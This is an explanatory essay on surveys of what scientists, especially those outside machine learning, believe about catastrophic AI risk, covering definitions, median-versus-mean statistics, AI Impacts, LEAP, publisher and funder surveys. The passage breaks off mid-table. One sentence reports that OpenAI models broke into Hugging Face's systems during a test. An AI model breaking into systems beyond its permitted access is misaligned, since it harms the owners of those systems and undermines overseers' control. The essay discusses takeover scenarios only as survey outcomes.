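# What scientists outside machine learning believe about catastrophic AI risk: the survey evidence

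## What counts as a belief about catastrophic AI risk, and who counts as an outside scientist

Surveys of catastrophic AI risk measure how likely people think it is that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, cause human extinction, or take control of the future away from humans. Most of these surveys cover machine learning researchers, who build and study programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest, which collected answers from 2,778 such researchers in the autumn of 2023. It was the third round of a series that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, began in 2016. Biologists, physicists, economists and other scientists have been asked these questions far less often, and usually in different words.

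Two scientists who expect the same future can give risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten if they answer different surveys, one of which includes an outcome that the other leaves out.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

The most exact definitions of "catastrophe" and "extinction" come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans (roughly 800 million people) within five years. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, which is looser than the biological definition because it includes cases where some people survive.

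Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction and also a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own affairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the term to several outcomes, including extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. The three terms therefore don't form a single scale of severity. A war that killed two billion people, and from which the rest recovered, would be a catastrophe in the XPT's sense but not an existential one. If humanity permanently lost control of its affairs and nobody died, that would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

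Suppose AI systems gradually come to run the ministries, courts, banks and armies of every large country. People keep their homes and food, and the population does not fall, but no election or protest can ever again change what the systems do. A geneticist might assign a 10% chance to this takeover happening this century, and a further 1% chance to AI killing everyone within a few years. Her answer to a survey would depend on which of these outcomes it asked about.

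Even the phrase "existential catastrophe" has no single meaning. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 follow-up to the tournament that used the phrase much more narrowly than Ord does, to mean either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output under $1 trillion a year or a population under one million.

| What the question asks about | Does the takeover count? | The geneticist's answer |
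| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of humans dying within five years (XPT, "catastrophe") | No | 1% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left (XPT, "extinction") | No | 1% |
| Extinction, or a million-year collapse of output or population (Rosenberg and colleagues) | No | 1% |
| Human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (Grace and colleagues) | Yes | 11% |
| Destruction of humanity's long-term potential (Ord) | Yes, if she thinks that potential needs human control | 11%, otherwise 1% |

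She has not changed her mind between the rows.

The definitions are narrow because a forecasting question needs a test that a later judge could apply, and deaths are easier to count than lost potential. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Josh Rosenberg writes that his team first wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of long-term potential. The team did ask separately by what year, if ever, AI will have displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future. The geneticist could have recorded her main worry there, although the team points out that not every participant would regard that displacement as bad.

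The outcome and time period a survey asks about can greatly affect how much groups appear to disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two camps put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and 20%, but their estimates for a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years were within ten percentage points of each other.

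### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about what a scientist believes comes in four kinds: a worry she mentions unprompted, a risk she ranks or a claim she agrees with, a probability she states, and a statement she signs. News reports often treat these four as interchangeable.

Unprompted worries come from open questions, which let respondents name whatever concerns them. If a chemist asked about the dangers of AI writes "fabricated data in journals", we learn what came to her mind first, but she may still think extinction is likely. She may have taken the question to be about her own work, or written down what she expects to see next year. Not mentioning catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. Mentioning it is somewhat stronger evidence of belief, since the question didn't suggest it, but we still can't tell how probable she thinks it is.

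A prompted question names the risk and asks for a judgement on it, so nobody has to interpret a respondent's silence, but it is often unclear what the answers measure. A physicist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in two can both honestly agree that AI "could" cause one. Answers on scales of concern are similarly ambiguous. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. The team concedes that a respondent might choose those words because a scenario would be disastrous or because it is likely, and that one cannot tell which from the results.

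People may give a risk higher priority than one they think is more likely, so a ranking of priorities can mislead about probabilities. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the XPT put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and that of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. But when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, they gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as more underfunded, which would make the two answers consistent.

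Of the four, only a stated probability gives a degree of belief, so it is the most useful for comparing groups. But it is easy to read too much into these numbers, because public lists of "p(doom)", the field's term for a personal estimate of the probability of AI disaster, combine very different claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, includes a list that runs from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to the review, many of the experts give no time limit, and "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

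A probability estimate also doesn't show how much thought went into it. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Scientists in other fields, such as soil science, have probably had no more. People who give low estimates may still be concerned. One participant in the sceptical group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

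Signatures are the most public kind of evidence and probably the hardest to interpret. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center verified signatories by email or personal contact, so there is little doubt that they signed, but it is less clear what they meant. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed the statement, but explained the same week in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, deserving similar effort.

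Others have done the same. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted early signatories of an earlier open letter, which had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A large majority of those who replied did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that he "disagreed with almost every line". This student paper was not peer reviewed and drew 37 replies to 143 emails, so it is too limited to show how common such signatories are, but it does establish that they exist. Nobody counts the scientists who read a petition and declined to sign it, or who never saw it, so the number of signatures can't be turned into a share of a profession.

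### Why the median and the mean disagree

Survey reports reduce hundreds of stated probabilities to one figure, and the choice of figure can change how high the estimates appear. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to cluster near zero, with a few very high ones. If ten scientists put the chance of extinction at 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 2, 4, 5, 8, 50 and 80 per cent, the median is 3 per cent and the mean is 15 per cent.

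The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, or (2 + 4) / 2 = 3%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, or 150 / 10 = 15%. Eight of the ten gave a number below the mean. The two most worried scientists account for 130 of the 150 points, so the mean mostly reflects their answers.

If the scientist who answered 80% had answered 20%, the mean would drop from 15% to 9% and the median would stay at 3%. If instead the four lowest answers had all been zero, the mean would drop only to 14.9% and the median would still be 3%. Neither the mean nor the median shows whether a scientist thinks extinction is impossible or gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

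The median, 3%, describes the typical respondent. The mean, 15%, is the probability that a reader should adopt if she thinks each of the ten scientists is equally likely to have the right number and has no other information. Reports also give the share of people at or above some threshold, and here two of the ten gave at least 10%. All three figures are accurate summaries of the same ten answers.

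The mean and median can differ widely in real surveys. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. They also asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" result fell from 14% to 9% while the median did not change, so whether AI researchers became less worried that year depends on which measure is used.

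### Who is outside machine learning

A scientist outside machine learning is a researcher whose main field is not building or studying machine learning systems. This includes economists and other social scientists. Whether someone counts depends on the subject of their current research, not on their degree or the tools they use.

A computational biologist who trains neural networks to predict the shapes of proteins counts as an outside scientist on this test, because she studies proteins and uses the network as a tool. Surveys seldom sort people this way. Organisers draw the people they invite from a list called a sampling frame. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six AI venues, so a biologist with one paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, could have been counted as an AI researcher, and the results for AI researchers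 probably include some outside scientists.

The economist who studies automation is easier to classify as an outside scientist, because she studies how machines affect wages and employment. She may know a great deal about this one consequence of AI without any special knowledge of how the systems fail.

Philosophers of AI fit the definition less clearly. A philosopher who writes about whether a machine can have goals counts as an outside scientist because her field is philosophy, but she would no longer count if she spent most of her time running experiments on language models. Even as an outsider, she has probably read the arguments for catastrophe more closely than most engineers have, so her answer doesn't indicate what a philosopher of language or a historian of science would say when first encountering the question.

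A physicist who now works on AI safety counts as inside machine learning, because he now studies machine learning systems. Max Tegmark of MIT is the familiar example. He trained as a physicist and is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) listed him under "AI Scientists". It listed Kevin Esvelt, a biologist also at MIT, under "Other Notable Figures", along with a co-founder of Skype. Anyone counting "physicists who signed" has to decide whether to include Tegmark, and can't use the list's headings to count outside scientists.

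Two analysts categorised applicants to the XPT by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements after discussion, according to a footnote that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the tournament, a "domain expert" is someone answering about their own field, so on AI questions the domain experts are the AI experts. Outside scientists, such as a nuclear specialist estimating the risk from AI, are among the "non-domain experts".

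Outside scientists' answers mean little without a comparison, and the surveys offer three comparison groups: machine learning researchers, the public, and an event audience. Machine learning researchers know the technology at first hand but have no special training in forecasting. Polls meant to represent a whole population show what people without a scientific specialty believe. An audience is a poor substitute for such a sample because people may attend because of the views being measured. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. This self-selection may not explain the whole gap, since the question's wording and answer format had also changed.

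The third group is superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, where predictions are scored once the outcomes are known. They need no expertise in the subject. Their record rests mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI, to distant dates, or to unprecedented events. Very small probabilities are also harder to check. A few dozen predictions made at 75% are enough to see whether about three in four come true, but checking a forecaster's "one in a million" predictions the same way would take millions of them.

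## The point of comparison: what machine learning researchers and current expert panels say

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% in 2022 and 2023. The median had risen to 10% by December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a smaller and more mixed group that it surveys every month. In mid-2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The two 5% figures are hardly comparable, because LEAP's question counted only disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

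### The AI Impacts surveys

For the 2022 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If another two or three in every hundred respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%.

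The 2023 round drew 2,778 replies. The median answer to the main extinction-or-disempowerment question was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to the journal version of the paper (Korzekwa et al.). Both rounds are now dated, since the first closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the second is three years old.

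Most of these researchers had no special interest in the subject. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. AI Impacts argues from this that worried enthusiasts don't drive the result, which seems right for the median. The researchers' limited attention to the subject also matters when comparing them with outside scientists, because someone who designs image classifiers and has seldom discussed superhuman machines knows far more than a geologist about how such systems work, but perhaps no more about whether they could end civilisation.

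AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the risk results second-hand. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Their median answer to the main extinction-or-disempowerment question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts asked three versions of that question, and the mean across all 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

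The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The most likely explanation is that people answer in round numbers. Few answer 7%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until slightly more than half the sample answers 10% or above, and then it jumps. That share was 51% in the fourth round, just enough to move the median, compared with 48% in 2022 on a differently worded question. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but by much less than the doubled median suggests.

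Respondents also expected HLMI sooner than in earlier rounds. Portfolio gives 2042 as the year by which they thought it had an even chance of existing, compared with 2047 in the 2023 round and 2059 in 2022. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. The gap is a reason to be careful with the risk figures too, since the same people gave them in the same sitting.

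On the scenario questions, which look thirty years ahead, extinction-style risks came well down the list. The spread of false information caused "substantial" or "extreme" concern among 83% of respondents, large-scale manipulation of public opinion among 77%, and a powerful AI with badly set goals among 46%. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article about the 2023 round, reports critics' view that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. That may be true of public debate, but the researchers seem able to worry about both speculative and everyday risks, and more of them are concerned about the everyday ones.

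A 10% median doesn't mean that researchers agree on policy either. AI Impacts asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In response, 34% chose a slower pace than the current one, 34% chose a faster pace, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more or much more work on AI safety.

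The fourth round's answers were more than 18 months old when it was published. They predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. One poll of researchers has come out since, but it is weak. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Just over 30% found it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another third found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% ruled it out. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% could choose "somewhat plausible", so the poll can't show whether the 10% median has moved.

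### Who sits on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. Each month the panel members get a new set of questions (a "wave"), and they answer with numbers and written reasons. At launch the institute counted four groups of experts:

- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 were professors
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
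- 68 economists, of whom 54 were professors
- 119 policy specialists, mostly at think tanks and research groups

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer alongside them, and the institute reports their results separately.

Of LEAP's 339 experts, 22% are computer scientists, 20% are economists and 35% are policy specialists. When the institute writes "the median expert", it means the median of this whole group. Economists count as scientists outside machine learning, so LEAP's expert median combines two groups that anyone comparing it with the AI Impacts surveys has to keep separate. LEAP has no separate group of biologists, physicists or chemists.

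The forecasts also vary widely around the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the early waves and found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers and disagreement between experts contributed roughly equally to the variation. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence.

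### How large an effect, and how good

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the main results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and dealt with AI's overall impact. Panel members placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave similar answers of 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

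The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether it is good or bad. An economist who expects AI to end poverty and one who expects it to kill everyone could both choose level 10. In a separate question in the same wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public predicted that AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These figures still don't give a probability of disaster, since a person can expect a good result overall and put a 10% chance on a terrible one. The institute's summary of this wave includes no question about catastrophe.

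### The wave that asked about catastrophe

The next wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did include a question about catastrophe. It closely followed the XPT's definition, with AI as the direct cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

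The Greek news site Insider.gr gives medians without any such assumption in its translation of a *Bloomberg* article. The article doesn't name the survey wave, but its date and question fit this one.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
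| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. So a good part of the disagreement about catastrophe could be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Suppose two panel members both put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and assume for simplicity that these are the only possibilities. If the first thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The second thinks it has a 75% chance and arrives at 8%. Their overall estimates differ even though they agree about how dangerous AI is at a given level of ability.

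The speed of AI progress can't explain all of the disagreement, though. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they differed on whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. One participant quoted by Insider.gr thought that deaths on this scale would most plausibly result from human decisions, with AI playing a secondary part. Others named engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an AI that turns on humanity.

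The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters were more pessimistic about this than experts, at 70% compared with 62% (the public said 35%). But they gave less than half the experts' figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that if the smaller event happens, superforecasters see about a 1 in 80 chance of the larger one following, and experts about 1 in 31. Superforecasters seem more confident that the harm would be stopped before it grew that large. Their estimate for the larger catastrophe by 2100 has hardly changed since the XPT, where it was 2.13%.

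Assuming rapid progress, the experts gave a median probability of 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for one caused by AI. The institute also calculated how much of each respondent's estimate of total catastrophic risk came from AI, as opposed to other causes such as nuclear war and pandemics. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and still about 30% with slow progress.

None of this covers the full range of outcomes in the AI Impacts question. The published summary of the wave contains no estimate for extinction or for a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive. This narrower range is probably one reason the LEAP figure is lower than the AI Impacts one, although the respondents and time limits also differ. Nobody has asked both groups both questions, so the size of each effect is unknown.

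Another recent panel used the word "catastrophic" for much smaller outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 AI experts answered questions over several rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The examples given were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. LEAP's threshold is about 800 times higher in deaths, and financial losses alone cannot meet it. The "over 10%" from this panel and the "0.3%" from LEAP, both for a catastrophe by 2030, are therefore estimates for different outcomes and do not show that the experts contradict each other.

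### Do the professions differ?

LEAP is one of the few projects that could show whether economists and computer scientists disagree about AI catastrophe, because both groups answer the same questions in the same month. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the catastrophe wave gives a single median for all experts, with no separate figures for economists, computer scientists, industry staff or policy specialists.

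The institute did publish a comparison for the first three waves, on questions about how fast AI will advance and spread. Researchers compared each pair of professions on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the four professions largely predict the same future, contrary to the common belief that economists are sceptical and company employees enthusiastic. With around 70 people in most of the groups, modest differences would be hard to detect, so the result is stronger evidence against large differences than it is for agreement.

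Economists may not share the 5% median for catastrophe, even if they agree with other experts about AI progress. In LEAP, experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts of how large AI's impact would be by 2040, but a few weeks later the experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters'. The 68 economists have presumably given their answers, and the institute could show whether they differ from other experts by publishing those answers separately.

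## General surveys of researchers about AI, and where catastrophe appears in them

Biologists, physicists and chemists have no group of their own on the LEAP panel, but they have answered many surveys about AI run by journals, publishers and research funders. These surveys mostly treat AI as a research tool. They cover harms to research, such as errors, fraud and biased data, and harms to society, such as misinformation and lost jobs. Threats to humanity's survival hardly appear. The closest item is a line about biological hazards and lethal drugs in a European funder's 2023 survey of its grantees.

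### Surveys about AI as a research tool

The journal *Nature* ran one of the best-known surveys of this kind in 2023. Richard Van Noorden and Jeffrey Perkel sent a questionnaire to scientists who had recently published and received 1,659 valid answers, a third of them from Europe, 28% from Asia and 20% from North America. According to *Was denken 1600 Wissenschaftler über KI*, a German-language account of the poll on uncutnews.ch, the harm to science that respondents named most often was growing reliance on pattern recognition instead of understanding. They also named biased data, easier fraud and research that nobody can reproduce. More than 60% worried about the spread of misinformation.

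One respondent thought that AI did more harm than good, because scientists who used it without knowing what they were doing would make false discoveries. More than half of the respondents expected AI tools to become "very important" or "essential" to their fields within a decade, as Library Learning Space's *A Nature survey finds that scientists are concerned, as well as excited* (2023) reports. Neither answer shows what the respondents think about extinction, since even someone who expects AI to be essential may also think it could kill everyone.

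It is also unclear how many of the 1,659 respondents were scientists outside machine learning. According to DailyAI, 48% developed or studied AI, 30% used it in their research without developing it, and 22% did neither. Some of the 48% were presumably biologists or chemists who build AI tools for their own field, and others were machine learning researchers. Van Noorden and Perkel warned that researchers interested in AI were much more likely to reply, so the results do not represent all scientists.

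Scientists' feelings about AI look much more negative in recent figures. When Nature polled researchers again in 2026, almost 48% of the 1,907 respondents felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries between December 2023 and February 2024, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*. Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024) reports that only 1% of the researchers in that survey felt negative, while 41% felt positive, 48% had mixed feelings and 10% were unsure.

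A rise from 1% to 48% in little more than two years would be extraordinary. Some of it may be real, but the two polls drew on different people, and nearly half of Elsevier's researchers said their feelings were mixed. The positive and negative shares in *Nature*'s poll leave only about 22% for all other answers, so many people Elsevier counted as mixed would probably have chosen positive or negative in *Nature*'s poll.

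In the 2026 poll, 63% of respondents said that the risks of using AI tools to help analyse data and scientific literature outweigh the benefits, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. They were judging the use of AI in research, not AI's danger to the world, so a headline such as "63% of scientists say AI's risks outweigh its benefits" would be misleading. Almost 60% also thought they would fall behind if they didn't use such tools.

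Wiley, another publisher, runs a survey series called ExplanAItions. The 2024 edition drew 4,946 responses, according to *Wiley study identifies emerging AI research applications* (2025), and the next one covered 2,430 researchers in August 2025. In *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers*, Wiley reported that 84% of them were using AI and 57% called the lack of guidelines and training a primary barrier to using it more.

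The same researchers became more worried about errors and less impressed by what AI could do. Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* reports that the share concerned about inaccuracies and "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, rose significantly from 51% the year before. In 2024 researchers believed that AI already outperformed humans in more than half of the uses Wiley presented, but in 2025 they believed this of fewer than a third. Most arguments for an AI catastrophe assume that the systems will be extremely capable. A chemist who discovers that her chatbot invents references may become more concerned about AI and, for the same reason, less inclined to think it could take over the world. Rising concern in surveys like Wiley's is therefore poor evidence that more scientists fear a catastrophe.

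*Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 researchers by Springer Nature and TBI Communications. The survey covered where researchers feel confident using AI, where they don't, and how publishers can support responsible use. These topics fit a publisher's responsibilities, which include setting disclosure rules for authors but not deciding whether dangerous AI systems get built.

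The American Institute of Physics asked physical scientists to pick the three most important issues affecting science and engineering (AIP, 2026). The options included climate change, public trust in science, federal funding and "Artificial Intelligence", with no mention of what about AI might concern respondents. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that federal funding came first by a wide margin, followed by public trust and AI.

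Physicists could have chosen AI because of fake papers or because of human extinction, and the total doesn't separate the two reasons. The question was about the scientific enterprise, so AI's ranking above climate change doesn't mean that physicists think AI is more dangerous to humanity. Over the next few years, large numbers of machine-written manuscripts may affect a physics department more than climate change does.

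### The European survey with an item on biological hazards

The European Research Council's *Use and impact of Artificial Intelligence in the scientific process* (2023) reprints the questionnaire, so readers can see exactly what respondents were able to say. The council, the EU's main funder of frontier research, surveyed 1,034 of its grantees between 16 October and 12 November 2023, and 300 replied. All had projects that developed, used or studied AI. Half of the respondents worked in the physical sciences and engineering (a category that includes computer science), 29% in the social sciences and humanities, and 18% in the life sciences.

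In one question, grantees rated ten possible challenges and risks on a four-point scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". Each item completed the sentence "By 2030 the use of AI in the scientific process will…". The table shows nine of the ten, some with shortened wording.

| What AI will do by 2030 | Kind of harm | "Highly likely" or "likely" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead to intrusive and discriminatory uses, such as mass surveillance | Society | 79% |
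| Make research less transparent and harder to replicate | Research | 71% |
| Increase the risk of bias | Research | 71% |
| Reinforce inequalities among researchers and organisations | Research | 68% |
| Increase reliance on correlations over deterministic approaches | Research | 66% |
| "Enhance the risk of misuse (e.g. bio hazard, lethal drugs development, etc.)" | Society | 64% |
| Suffer from the concentration of AI development outside the EU | Research | 63% |
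| Make AI research less diverse because large companies dominate | Research | 61% |
| Lead to a shortage of AI skills and specialists | Research | 55% |

The tenth item said that AI would take over scientific jobs and severely affect researchers' careers, which 59% thought unlikely or highly unlikely.

The misuse item comes closest to catastrophe, because engineered pathogens are one of the main ways people think AI could help to kill a large part of humanity. Most of these scientists (64%) expected AI to increase the risk of such misuse, but they were judging only whether the risk would rise, not how high it would get. Suppose a virologist thinks the yearly chance of a deadly engineered epidemic is 1 in 10,000 without AI and 2 in 10,000 with it. She could honestly call it "highly likely" that AI will enhance the risk, and a colleague who thinks AI will raise the chance to 1 in 10 would choose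 the same answer. The item also covers lethal drugs, which might kill only a handful of people.

Life scientists, who presumably know the most about pathogens, were no more worried about biological misuse than physical scientists and engineers. In both groups 60% thought increased misuse likely or highly likely, compared with 72% in the social sciences and humanities. That 12-point gap could well be chance, because the survey had only about 54 life scientists and 87 respondents from the social sciences and humanities. It is therefore weak evidence that people who know more biology worry less about its misuse.

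A second question asked grantees to choose up to three risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from a list of eight. The most common choices were the spread of false information or inaccurate scientific knowledge (62%), damage to research integrity (50%) and overreliance on AI (46%). Neither question had an option for human extinction or loss of control over AI. Both let grantees write in another answer, but only 1% of respondents, or about three people, did so on the generative AI question.

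The report's most dramatic view of the future comes from Giulio Ruffini, a grantee who works at the company Neuroelectrics. He expected AI to amplify human thinking at first and then to take over science in collaboration with people. Later, he wrote, humans might be too primitive to be relevant to research, and "at some later stage, AIs will become a new species". He didn't call this a danger. Of his fellow grantees, 76% thought it unlikely or highly unlikely that AI would conduct a scientific process from start to finish on its own by 2030.

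### The Nobel laureates' poll

Times Higher Education's *Do great minds think alike* (2017) reports what 50 Nobel laureates in science, medicine and economics saw as the biggest threat to humankind. About 235 such laureates were living at the time. The magazine ran the poll with the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, which organise a yearly conference of prizewinners.

One in three laureates named the environment, including global warming and overpopulation, and 23% named nuclear war. Another 8% named pandemics or antibiotic resistance, and 6% named fundamentalism or terrorism. Two named AI, and two named Donald Trump. Some gave more than one answer.

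This question was at least about humanity, so the rarity of AI among the answers is some evidence that few laureates considered it the greatest danger. It is much weaker evidence about how many took the danger seriously. A laureate who put the chance of an environmental disaster at 20% and of an AI disaster at 10% would naturally have named only the environment. One laureate listed AI, along with pandemics and nuclear war, among "several low probability but quite existential threats to humanity." This laureate believed that AI could threaten humanity's existence but that the chance was low, and a tally of biggest threats can't show both beliefs.

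The sample is also small. Even if the 50 had been randomly selected scientists, two mentions would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

The poll also predates ChatGPT by five years. When asked whether AI and robotics would eventually reduce the need for human researchers, half of the laureates said "not likely" and another 24% said "definitely not". One remarked that robots have no imagination or vision. People with such low expectations of AI have little reason to fear that machines will outwit humanity, though some of the laureates may have changed their minds since.

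Brian Schmidt, an astrophysicist who shared the 2011 physics prize, made the most vivid remark about machines replacing people, though, like Ruffini, he was answering a different question. He thought AI would probably assist researchers without replacing them. But he added that if people did create an advanced intelligence, they could let it do all the work and enjoy the beach, or find themselves "overrun by our new self-created masters". He was probably joking, and it is unclear from the article whether he was one of the two who named AI as the biggest threat.

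### What it means when scientists don't mention extinction

Scientists rarely bring up AI catastrophe in these results. How strongly this suggests that they don't believe in it depends on how likely a believer would have been to mention extinction in the particular survey. The same caveat applies to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, which draws a similar conclusion about AI researchers from a University College London survey.

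Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 scientists think AI has at least a 10% chance of ending humanity, and that the other 700 would never mention extinction. The table shows how these 1,000 people would answer three different surveys. The shares of the 300 who mention extinction are invented, but their order across the surveys is realistic.

| What respondents see | Believers who mention extinction | Scientists who don't mention it | Believers among those who don't |
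| --- | --- | --- | --- |
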